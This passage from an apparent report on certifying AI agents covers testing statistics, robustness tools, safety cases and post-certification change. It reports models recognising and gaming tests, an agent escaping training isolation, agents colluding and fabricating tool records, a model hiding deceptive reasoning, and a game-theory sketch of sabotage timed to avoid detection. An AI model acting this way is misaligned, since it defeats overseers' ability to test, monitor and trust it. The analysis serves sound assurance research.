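In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, announced a focus group with a broader task, covering trust and identity for people and AI agents. ITU (2026) lists the planned results as shared definitions, designs for identity systems, ways for different systems to recognise each other's credentials, and security benchmarks for assessing agents continuously. The group considers identity alone insufficient, because others also need to know whether and when to trust an agent to act (ITU). The group scheduled its first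 meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027. As Constantin explains, the agency uses focus groups to gather experts before any formal standard exists, so certifiers will have nothing from this one to assess against for some time.

### Privacy, small developers and gatekeepers

A log that can settle a dispute about the purchase of a washing machine also records what else the buyer looked at. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could show attackers which agents are worth targeting and which websites to infect to reach them. Less anonymity could also endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Zhang and Xu ask for both detailed logs and minimal data, but these requirements conflict. If an agent's provider deletes everything when the user withdraws permission, nobody can later investigate what the agent did. A standard would have to specify which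 records to keep, for how long, and who may read them.

The owner's name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a legal claim, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to find owners without registering every agent in advance. The method places distinctive text, called a canary, in material the agent reads, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for that text to find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when owners were not trying to hide. Others carry the signal in the meaning of the text and survive paraphrasing. Because the method depends on the supplier's records, it would not work for an agent that someone runs entirely on their own computer.

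Certification costs small developers more per user because much of the cost is fixed. If audits, secure logs and insurance cost 100,000 dollars a year, a company with a million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with a thousand pays 100 dollars per user. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that overly strict certification could become a barrier to entry, which is one reason they want light requirements for low-risk tasks such as comparing products.

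Even a cheap certificate is of little use if the large platforms ignore it or control who gets one. Zhang and Xu consider three possible certifiers. A platform knows its own systems best, but may use safety as a pretext to exclude agents that compete with its assistant. A government agency has less of a conflict of interest, but may be slow to update its rules. They lean towards independent auditors under public oversight when the platform competes with the agents' developers. Whoever certifies, they would require a platform to give logged technical reasons for a refusal and would let the developer appeal.

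Who writes the standard raises a similar concern. At launch, FIDO's group on agent authentication had chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI and vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta, and the payments group had chairs from Mastercard and Visa (FIDO Alliance). The work needs these companies' expertise, and an open standard could leave small developers less dependent on them than a separate system for each company would. But several of them sell agents or run the shops and payment networks that agents need to reach, so they could benefit from rules that suit their own products.

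A poor choice could also be hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet and lets any network operator claim to have a route to another network. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it down worldwide. A version of the protocol that verifies such claims exists, but operators have been slow to adopt it, partly because they benefit only when enough others switch too.

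## How much testing does a safety claim need?

An assessor can check a payment system's fixed refund limit of 100 dollars with a few attempts, because a system that rejects a refund of 101 dollars today will almost certainly reject it tomorrow. An agent that judges whether a customer deserves a refund is less predictable. It may judge a hundred requests correctly and then pay a fraudster. An assessor needs many tests to estimate how often this happens, and the number depends mainly on how rare the failures are supposed to be.

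### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose a retailer claims that its agent pays fewer than 1 in 100 fraudulent refund requests. If the agent fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 100 would pass 100 tests in a row 37 per cent of the time, so passing 100 tests is weak evidence for the claim.

The assessor can choose n so that an agent this bad would have at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean run:

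(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so the assessor needs roughly 3/p tests. For a limit of 1 failure in 100, the exact number is 299. Statisticians say that a run of this length without a failure supports the claim with 95 per cent confidence. This means that an agent failing at exactly the limit would produce such a run at most 5 per cent of the time, not that this agent has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit.

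If the assessor wants to allow one failure, the chance to keep below 5 per cent becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), which raises the number of tests by more than half:

| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4.7 billion |

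The longer test is fairer to good agents. If the limit is 1 failure in 100 attempts, an agent that fails only 1 time in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of passing the test with 299 attempts and a 92 per cent chance of passing the one with 473. But the assessor must choose between the tests in advance, because extending the shorter one after a failure gives a bad agent a second chance to pass.

Repeated attempts cause the same problem. If a developer submits ten versions of an agent, each of which fails 1 time in 100, the chance that at least one passes the test is about 40 per cent. A certifier therefore needs to know about every attempt, including any the developer made privately with the same test.

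The delivery agent broke 20 of its 500 understood promises, or 4 per cent. Even if the trials were independent, its true rate of breaking promises could be nearly 6 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was no more than 5 per cent, a certifier would have needed more trials or fewer broken promises.

### Tests that resemble real use

The formula assumes that each test is drawn independently and at random from the situations the agent will meet. The 540 trials of the delivery test covered only 27 combinations of circumstances, so they provide strong evidence about those combinations but much weaker evidence about the thousands of other ways a courier might ask for a commitment. Testing 3,000 variants of one attack may likewise provide little more evidence than testing a few different attacks.

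A test set can also omit part of the agent's work. If a tenth of customers write in Spanish and every test is in English, the agent could pass 3,000 tests in a row and still mishandle 10 per cent of its requests. Drawing tests at random from past requests helps, but the sample becomes outdated when the retailer adds a product or enters a new country. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is not true of every system.

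A failure rate measured on ordinary requests cannot support a claim about security, because attackers choose their requests to cause failures. A sentence that tricks the agent may occur by chance once in a billion messages, but a thief who discovers it will send it repeatedly. A security claim therefore needs testers who actively look for weaknesses.

For many commercial uses, a few thousand well-chosen tests are enough. If a retailer receives 20,000 fraudulent refund requests a year and loses 50 dollars on each one it pays, a system that wrongly pays 1 in 1,000 of them loses it 1,000 dollars a year. Claims about deaths are harder to support. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the rate of fatal car accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show by road testing alone that a self-driving car causes fewer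 than 1 fatal accident per billion miles, a company would need to drive about 3 billion miles without one. This would take 30 years with a thousand cars each driving 100,000 miles a year, and any major software update might restart the count.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

Someone has to choose an acceptable failure rate before anyone can calculate how many tests are needed, and EU law does not set one. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes separating this choice from the measurement.

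In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain, ε, the range of variation the system must handle, such as changes in lighting or phrasing. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit. Driving within the limit still kills people, but society accepts the remaining accidents in exchange for mobility. They think regulators should make this choice in public, rather than developers making it for themselves.

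In the second stage, the developer uses a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system gets its certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ. Anyone with access to the system can repeat the measurement, and the developer must repeat it after a material update or a change in where the system is used. The certificate does not cover fairness, deliberate attacks or inputs outside the domain.

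Under this arrangement, a court or a newspaper could find out what failure rate the authority had accepted for a hiring tool and object to it. Simple counting would offer the same advantage, since an authority could publish a limit of 1 in 1,000 and ask for 2,995 tests without a failure. But counting takes too long for very low limits, so Levy and Perl rely on RoMA and gRoMA, two statistical tools that Levy helped develop.

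### How RoMA and gRoMA work

RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, estimates how often small random changes to an input would make a neural network misclassify it. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it with aviation certification in mind. It needs the network's confidence scores but not its code or internal weights. Take a photograph that a network correctly labels "pedestrian":

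1. RoMA makes many copies of the photograph with small random changes, none larger than the domain allows.
2. It runs each copy through the network and records the highest confidence score that the network gives to a wrong label.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
4. From the mean and spread of the curve, it calculates the probability that a wrong label would score high enough to count as a failure.

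Suppose 1,000 copies give wrong-label scores that average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and that a score of 0.50 counts as a failure. That threshold is five standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score would exceed it about once in 3.5 million draws. An assessor who counted failures directly would need some 10 million copies to support that failure rate. RoMA needs only 1,000 because it assumes that the scores remain normally distributed far beyond the range observed.

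A sample of 1,000 cannot confirm that assumption. If a rare pattern of changed pixels makes the network fail on 1 copy in 10,000, the sample has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and RoMA's estimate will be far too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a sample can miss such a "narrow but catastrophic" weakness.

RoMA deals with one photograph at a time. gRoMA extends it to a whole category, such as all photographs of pedestrians. It draws a sample of images from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then calculates a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a limit on how far a sample's average is likely to be from the true average.

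*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) measured the robustness of a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories, using 100 pictures for each. The scores ranged from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes, and each category took less than 21 minutes to test. The margin of error was 5 percentage points, so the failure rate could still be about 5 per cent even for aeroplanes.

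A smaller margin requires many more pictures. If individual scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(1/α) / (2t²) pictures for a margin of t and a probability α of being wrong. With α at 1 per cent, a margin of 5 points takes 922 pictures, while a margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 billion billion. The test of gRoMA needed only 100 pictures under the assumption that the scores stayed within five standard deviations of their average, so its bound is only as reliable as that assumption.

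gRoMA also skips pictures the network already gets wrong. The network in the test was 93.7 per cent accurate, so about 6 per cent of ordinary pictures were left out of the score. A car could thus get an excellent score for the pedestrians it recognises while missing others completely, so a certifier would have to measure accuracy separately.

### Checking RoMA against exact counts

For very small networks, the Exact Count algorithm can calculate the true failure rate by dividing the possible inputs into regions and classifying each one. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares it with RoMA on two groups of networks, one synthetic and one from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions and whose networks have about 300 neurons each.

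Exact Count finished on six of the synthetic networks, and RoMA's estimates came within 1 percentage point of the exact figures. Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours on any of the five ACAS Xu networks. RoMA took less than 16 minutes for each and gave scores between 97.21 and 99.18 per cent, but nobody knows how accurate these were. Levy and Perl mistakenly describe the close match as a result on the ACAS Xu networks.

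The six networks were also poor stand-ins for a safe system, since they failed on 10 to 95 per cent of inputs. An error of one percentage point matters little at those rates, but it is ten million times larger than a failure limit of one in a billion. In four of the six cases, RoMA slightly overestimated the network's reliability.

RoMA's guarantee depends on scores following a normal distribution, and the scores of language models do not always follow one. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested two versions of BERT, an early language model, that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82 per cent of sentences with one version and 75 per cent with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores did not fit a normal distribution even after the transformation. Even without the guarantee, RoMA's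 estimates were within 0.2 points of an exhaustive count.

Levy and Perl suggest two remedies. The assessor can count every possible variation, which is feasible only for a small domain, or narrow the domain until the scores fit the method's assumptions. Narrowing the domain could produce a certificate that covers synonyms but not spelling mistakes, although customers' messages contain both. Neither remedy makes the method suitable for an agent that negotiates with a courier, because such an agent writes free text and takes a series of actions, so there is no fixed list of labels whose scores RoMA could examine.

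### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. They take their limit from aviation, one failure in a billion hours, and divide it among three causes: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each cause has a weight that reflects how often the car meets it. The weighted failure rates must add up to no more than the limit:

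ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ

The following numbers are invented to show how such a budget works:

| Cause | Share of driving time | Failures allowed per billion hours with this cause | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 5% | 4 | 0.2 |
| Scratches | 1% | 30 | 0.3 |
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 1.0 |

A developer can use the budget to find which conditions the car handles badly. If the car fails the limit for glare, the developer can retrain the network on pictures with glare and repeat that part of the test. The result also depends on the weight given to each condition, so the same car would exceed the total in a country where glare is present for 20 per cent of driving time.

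The example is a plan, with no measurements from an actual car. To carry it out, someone would have to convert gRoMA's estimate of failures per picture into failures per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. One misread picture rarely causes a crash, but consecutive pictures are similar, so the network may repeat an error for several seconds.

### What formal proof can and cannot cover

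A formal proof can cover a whole range of inputs without sampling. For a photograph x₀, a verifier can try to prove that the network gives the same label to every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε at each pixel. If the property is false, the verifier can produce a picture in that range that the network labels differently. Katz and colleagues proved properties of ACAS Xu networks in this way.

The method needs access to the network's weights, and the work grows steeply with the network's size. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. Proofs about large language models would have to cover billions of parameters.

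A proof also requires someone to write the property in mathematics, a limitation that a bigger computer would not remove. This is easy for "no pixel changes by more than 4 per cent" but not for "the picture shows a pedestrian", because the only available definition may be the judgement of people or of another network. A proof about small changes to one photograph therefore does not cover a pedestrian in an unusual coat. A property such as "deals fairly with couriers" would be even harder to define.

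Formal proof is more practical for the ordinary software around an AI system. The rule that an agent may never spend more than 100 dollars is precise, and the program that enforces it can be short. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designs of this kind, in which simple components guard a complex one, so that safety depends as little as possible on the AI. They add that a guard may itself need AI, as in a self-driving car, which uses it to recognise what is on the road.

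### How aviation reaches one in a billion

Levy and Perl's limit of one in a billion comes from rules for commercial aircraft. A fault that would prevent a safe landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the life of all aircraft of one type. As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, that can mean up to a billion flights, which works out at about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/p rule, testing would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

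Manufacturers identify hazards and write requirements that remove or reduce them. They then show that the specification follows the requirements, that the program follows the specification, and that anything else in the program is harmless. DO-178, the aviation software standard, requires records that trace each step.

This work reduces the testing that remains. Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident, from the design and the records, that a system has no dangerous faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours of testing without a failure then justify expecting about 10n more hours without one. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing is enough to begin, and ten copies running at once can complete that in six weeks. The first year's flying then provides evidence for the second year, when more aircraft are in service.

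The analogy with AI is weakest here. Engineers understand why a conventional flight-control program works, whereas developers discover how a neural network behaves by training it and observing it. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that such a network qualifies for the tenfold credit. Levy and Perl keep aviation's number but replace most of the process behind it with sampling, which cannot reach that number on its own.

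Even aviation's certification process can miss flaws in a program's requirements. Levy and Perl note that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that this record may give little reassurance. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS did what Boeing required, but the requirements let it act on a single sensor and assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly.

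Checking that program against its requirements, even a billion times, would not have exposed the fault. Bloomfield and Rushby think the requirements, and their underlying assumptions about the environment, are often the most error-prone part of engineering. The retailer could make a similar mistake by requiring its agent to refuse any refund above 100 dollars. The agent may obey perfectly while paying the same thief 99 dollars every day.

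### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe to use for a given purpose under given conditions. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives reasons and evidence for each. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted it.

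For the refund agent, the main claim might be that fewer than 1 in a million fraudulent requests leads to a payment. Testing that directly would take about 3 million attempts. A safety case could combine several claims:

- The agent approves fewer than 1 in 1,000 fraudulent requests. The evidence is a clean run of 2,995 tests.
- A separate payment check stops all but 1 in 1,000 of the fraudulent refunds that the agent approves. The evidence is another 2,995 tests, which use the kind of request that fools the agent.
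- The two do not share a weakness. The evidence is the design: the payment check consults the bank's records and ignores the agent's account of the order.
- If fraud gets through anyway, someone notices and stops the agent within an hour. The evidence is a drill and the records of past incidents.

If the first three claims are true, about 6,000 tests are enough to support a combined rate below 1 in a million. Each set of tests has a 5 per cent chance of misleading the assessor, so the confidence in both together is at least 90 per cent. The result depends heavily on the third claim, that the agent and the payment check fail independently. If one forged receipt can fool both, the combined rate could be close to 1 in 1,000. No amount of testing the two separately would reveal this, but a reviewer who reads the argument can see that it assumes independence and check whether the design supports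 it.

OpenAI has begun to apply the idea to its most capable models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new abilities bring new complexity.

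OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out four protections that an argument for a model's safety could draw on: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it. During research OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. A model must pass a safety review before employees use it in their ordinary work, and another before its release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

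An incident from that September shows how evidence can change such an argument. A model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and sent questions to an outside chatbot, which disproved the claim that isolation would hold. Monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The argument shows that isolation failed, monitoring worked and the shutdown was too slow, whereas a count of successful tests would have recorded only one failure.

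OpenAI's own safety group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders test the most capable models before release, but they do not certify the whole safety argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to judge whether companies comply with future regulation. An independent certifier would then need access to design records and incident reports as well as the model.

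A safety case can look thorough even when its argument is weak. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also criticise many AI safety cases for concentrating on tests at release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it passes its tests. Explaining why a problem should not arise therefore supports a safety claim better than failing to find that problem in a finished model.

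Test results can also give only weak support for a claim. One published safety case includes an argument, originally from Google DeepMind, that an AI system lacks the abilities it would need to cause harm by deceiving its overseers. The evidence came from simplified tasks that stood in for real situations. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a review that found these tasks gave only weak support for the stronger claims, namely that the system lacked the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation.

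## Can a system pass its tests and then behave differently?

A test result is useful only if the system goes on behaving in much the same way after the test. Four things can prevent this:

- The developer tunes the system to a test whose content is known in advance.
- The system recognises the test and behaves differently because of it.
- Someone changes the system after it gets its certificate.
- The system stays the same, but the world it works in changes.

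The calculation of how many tests a claim needs assumes that none of these has happened.

### Tuning a system to a known test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the engine to low-emission mode. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, give this and some less famous cases as examples of what could happen with AI. Some smartphones run faster when they detect a common benchmark. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a firmware update. The change was set to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

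Developers can tune a system to a test without being dishonest. Suppose a certifier tests refund agents with 300 published requests, 40 of which come with forged receipts. A developer who trains an agent on similar receipts may get one that spots only that kind of forgery. Published questions can also get into a model's training data by accident, because developers train models on much of the internet, and people write more about a test the more useful it is.

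The usual remedy is to publish the requirement but keep the questions secret, and to write new ones for each assessment. The developer can then prepare for forged receipts in general but not for particular ones. The certifier can also compare scores on old and new questions of equal difficulty. If an agent gets 98 per cent on the published set and 85 per cent on the new one, the certifier should base the certificate on the 85 per cent score.

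Volkswagen's software only had to detect that a test was under way, so secret questions would not have stopped the company. An inspector has to measure the exhaust on an ordinary road, where the software has no signs of a test to detect. Similarly, an inspector can check the refund agent by sending test requests through the website customers use, or by reviewing a random sample of refunds the agent has already paid.

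### Models that recognise a test

A system can come to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to. Kovařík and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers evolved digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and tried to keep them from multiplying quickly by checking at certain times how fast they multiplied. The organisms evolved to multiply quickly except during the checks.

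Language models can often recognise a test by its content, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of it in 2025, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to tell the two kinds apart. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

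Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the request came from a genuine need or from someone probing the model. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest: 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. All three companies have since released stronger models.

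The study also found two sources of error in such measurements. Questions that work well for one model can understate another's ability by up to 0.08, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1. The choice of real transcripts can also change which model appears most aware. In one comparison, all six models acting as judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. These differences came mainly from the writing style of the model in the conversation, and less from the tasks that users brought.

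These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but a model that can do this may never consider the question while it works. It could also hide what it recognises, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the answers were honest.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognising a test changes what its models do. For each transcript from its automated audits, an investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of the test shaped the model's choices. A score of 6 or more means the awareness is connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

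The post's main complaint is that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The direction of the change matters, since a model that suspects a test may behave better in order to pass, or worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. If the model behaves the same either way, a certifier can ignore its suspicion. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its guidelines for Claude, and allows the model to mention that it suspects a test.

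A certifier could estimate how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour by running each task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once without. Suppose the delivery agent keeps 97 per cent of its promises when the courier is called "Test Courier 1" and 88 per cent when the courier has an ordinary name and address. The 97 per cent figure is then not reliable evidence about real use, and even 88 per cent may be too high, because the agent may have recognised some of the realistic trials as tests.

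Tests made from real conversations are harder to recognise as tests. Researchers at OpenAI proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and letting the new model write its own. This does not remove every clue. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, the style of the model that wrote the earlier part still affected whether the conversation looked real.

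### When more tests do not help

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to work out how far a clean test record can be trusted if a system chooses its behaviour strategically. Their argument applies to any system that behaves as if it were planning, as Volkswagen's software did, whether or not the system is conscious or wants anything.

In their example, a company runs an AI coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never sabotages the code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would prefer to write code with security holes. The value of a clean record depends on what a misaligned assistant can do:

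- It sabotages 1 per cent of tasks at random, whatever the circumstances. It would pass all 1,000 tests about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record is excellent evidence that the assistant is not misaligned.
- It always knows when it is in a test. It behaves well in all 1,000 tests and sabotages the code afterwards. A clean record provides no evidence, and the chance of misalignment is still even.
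- It can never tell tests from real use. It has to choose one rate of sabotage, p, for both.

In the third case, suppose the assistant gains 1 point for each act of sabotage after release and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of tasks it then sabotages:

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

This is greatest when p is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and if it passes, it sabotages about 10 of the 10,000 tasks. The risk of getting caught keeps the damage small. If the assistant also gained more than about a thousandth of a point from each task it did honestly after release, the same calculation implies that it should never sabotage anything.

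Most real systems would fall between the last two cases, because they sometimes notice a clue about whether they are being tested. Suppose one customer in ten shows the assistant something no test can contain, such as a payment that a real bank has confirmed. A misaligned assistant that behaves perfectly until it sees such a clue would pass any number of tests, yet sabotage 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks. If the clues mostly appear in tests instead, the assistant may take their absence as a sign of real use and misbehave. A test without clues can then catch it, and adding more such tests helps.

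Certifiers therefore need to look for clues in real use as well as in their tests. For example, if the assistant does not need to see the bank's confirmation, they could ask the developer to hide it.

All of this assumes that the examiner can recognise sabotage. In an older experiment, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping an object, and it learned to look as if it were doing so. Testers who judge by appearances will miss such failures however many tests they run.

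Kovařík and colleagues offer their models as illustrations. Today's systems are less consistent than the ideal strategist, which gives testers more chances to catch them. But some have begun to work against their testers. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work in isolation. Depp recounts in *Certified Uncertain* that about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and that some looked into altering the evidence the evaluators would inspect. Investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found fabricated records of tool use in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed. The main model was an internal research system, so the figure is weak evidence about commercial agents. The fabrication still gives certifiers a reason to keep their own records of a test where the agent cannot reach them.

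### Reading a model's internal activity

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. An examiner with access to the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, can look for signs of this:

1. The examiner gives the model many texts from tests and many from real use, and records the internal activity for each.
2. A simple program, called a probe, learns which patterns of activity separate the two groups.
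3. During the certification test, the examiner runs the probe. A high reading suggests that the model has recognised the test.

The examiner can also try to offset the model's recognition that it is being tested. The average difference between the two groups of recordings gives a direction in the model's activity. Subtracting that direction while the model runs, a technique called steering, can make the model act more as it would in real use. Li and colleagues report that several teams, including Hua and colleagues (2025), have changed models' safety-related behaviour this way.

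Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly dropped to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising the tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to partly offset this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

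A certifier who saw only the first result would have approved a model with a hidden fault, but the second result is not exact either. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers offset only part of the recognition, or lower, because interfering with a model's activity may itself cause misbehaviour. An examiner could check for this last possibility by testing whether random changes of the same size have a similar effect.

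*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. The method trains two copies of the model together. The first describes a piece of internal activity, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

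Such tools are becoming more necessary because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs monitors based on translated internal activity in production, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

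For now, a certifier could treat a high reading as a reason to investigate but should not treat a low one as proof that the model was unaware. Outside examiners usually cannot see the internal activity of commercial models, so they need the developer's cooperation to take these readings. A developer who trains a model to produce low readings may also teach it to evade the probe. Kovařík and colleagues note a similar case in which OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning that showed deceptive intent, and the model learned to hide the reasoning and continued the behaviour. Certifiers should therefore keep some of their probes out of training, just as they keep some of their questions secret.

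### Changes to the system after certification

Suppose the refund agent gets its certificate in March, and in April the marketing department adds "Do whatever it takes to keep the customer happy" to its instructions. The agent starts approving refunds it would have refused in March. The same could happen if the model's supplier releases an update, or if someone gives the agent a new tool.

A certificate can guard against this by naming the exact version and configuration that the certifier tested, including the model, instructions, tools and permissions. The certifier can also compute a digital fingerprint of these files, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A courier's agent could ask for the current fingerprint and compare it with the one on the certificate. If the model runs on its supplier's computers, the retailer cannot compute a fingerprint for it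 and needs the supplier's commitment not to change that version. An agent that remembers past conversations is harder still to certify, because its memory changes every day.

If every change ended the certificate, companies would put off useful ones, such as security fixes. A standard could let the retailer correct its opening hours without a new test but require one when it changes the model, the tools or the instructions about refunds. A short test can find a large fault. By the 3/p rule, 100 random requests will usually expose a version that mishandles 3 per cent of requests. Retesting every three months, as AIUC-1 requires, limits how long an unreported change can go unnoticed.

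### Changes in the world

The refund agent could also get worse with no change to its files. Suppose it accepts photos as proof that goods arrived broken. In January, 1 in 100 refunds it approves is fraudulent. By June, thieves have learned to fake convincing photos of broken goods with an image generator, and the figure is 1 in 10. The fingerprint still matches, and the agent would pass January's test again.

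The remedy is to monitor results and update the tests. Each month, the retailer could pick 200 approved refunds at random and ask the customers to send the goods back. It would expect to find two frauds at January's rate and twenty at June's. If it found more than six, the certificate could require it to stop accepting photographs and inform the certifier, who would then add generated pictures to the next test. At January's rate, the retailer would find more than six by chance only about once in 200 months.

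It is easy to check whether an agent has broken any plates, but harder to monitor whether it is pursuing a strategy that its owner did not approve. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many techniques for such monitoring are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could get worse as AI develops.

### One-off certificates and continuous assurance

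Jeffrey Depp, writing for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, concludes from these difficulties that governments should not certify AI systems as safe. He argues that no finite set of tests can establish how a changing system will behave with every user, tool and update. Much of the relevant knowledge does not exist until people use the system, so tests written beforehand cannot cover it. He also expects official certificates to create false confidence and favour large companies.

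Depp still sees a role for testing, but his model is drug manufacturing, where testing samples of finished tablets cannot reveal every variation in materials, equipment and temperature. US regulators therefore divide validation into three stages: designing the production process, showing that it works, and continuing to verify it during production. He wants AI developers to limit agents' permissions, record versions and design decisions, release systems gradually, monitor them and repeat tests after significant changes. Developers would set out the evidence in an assurance case, which is much the same as a safety case.

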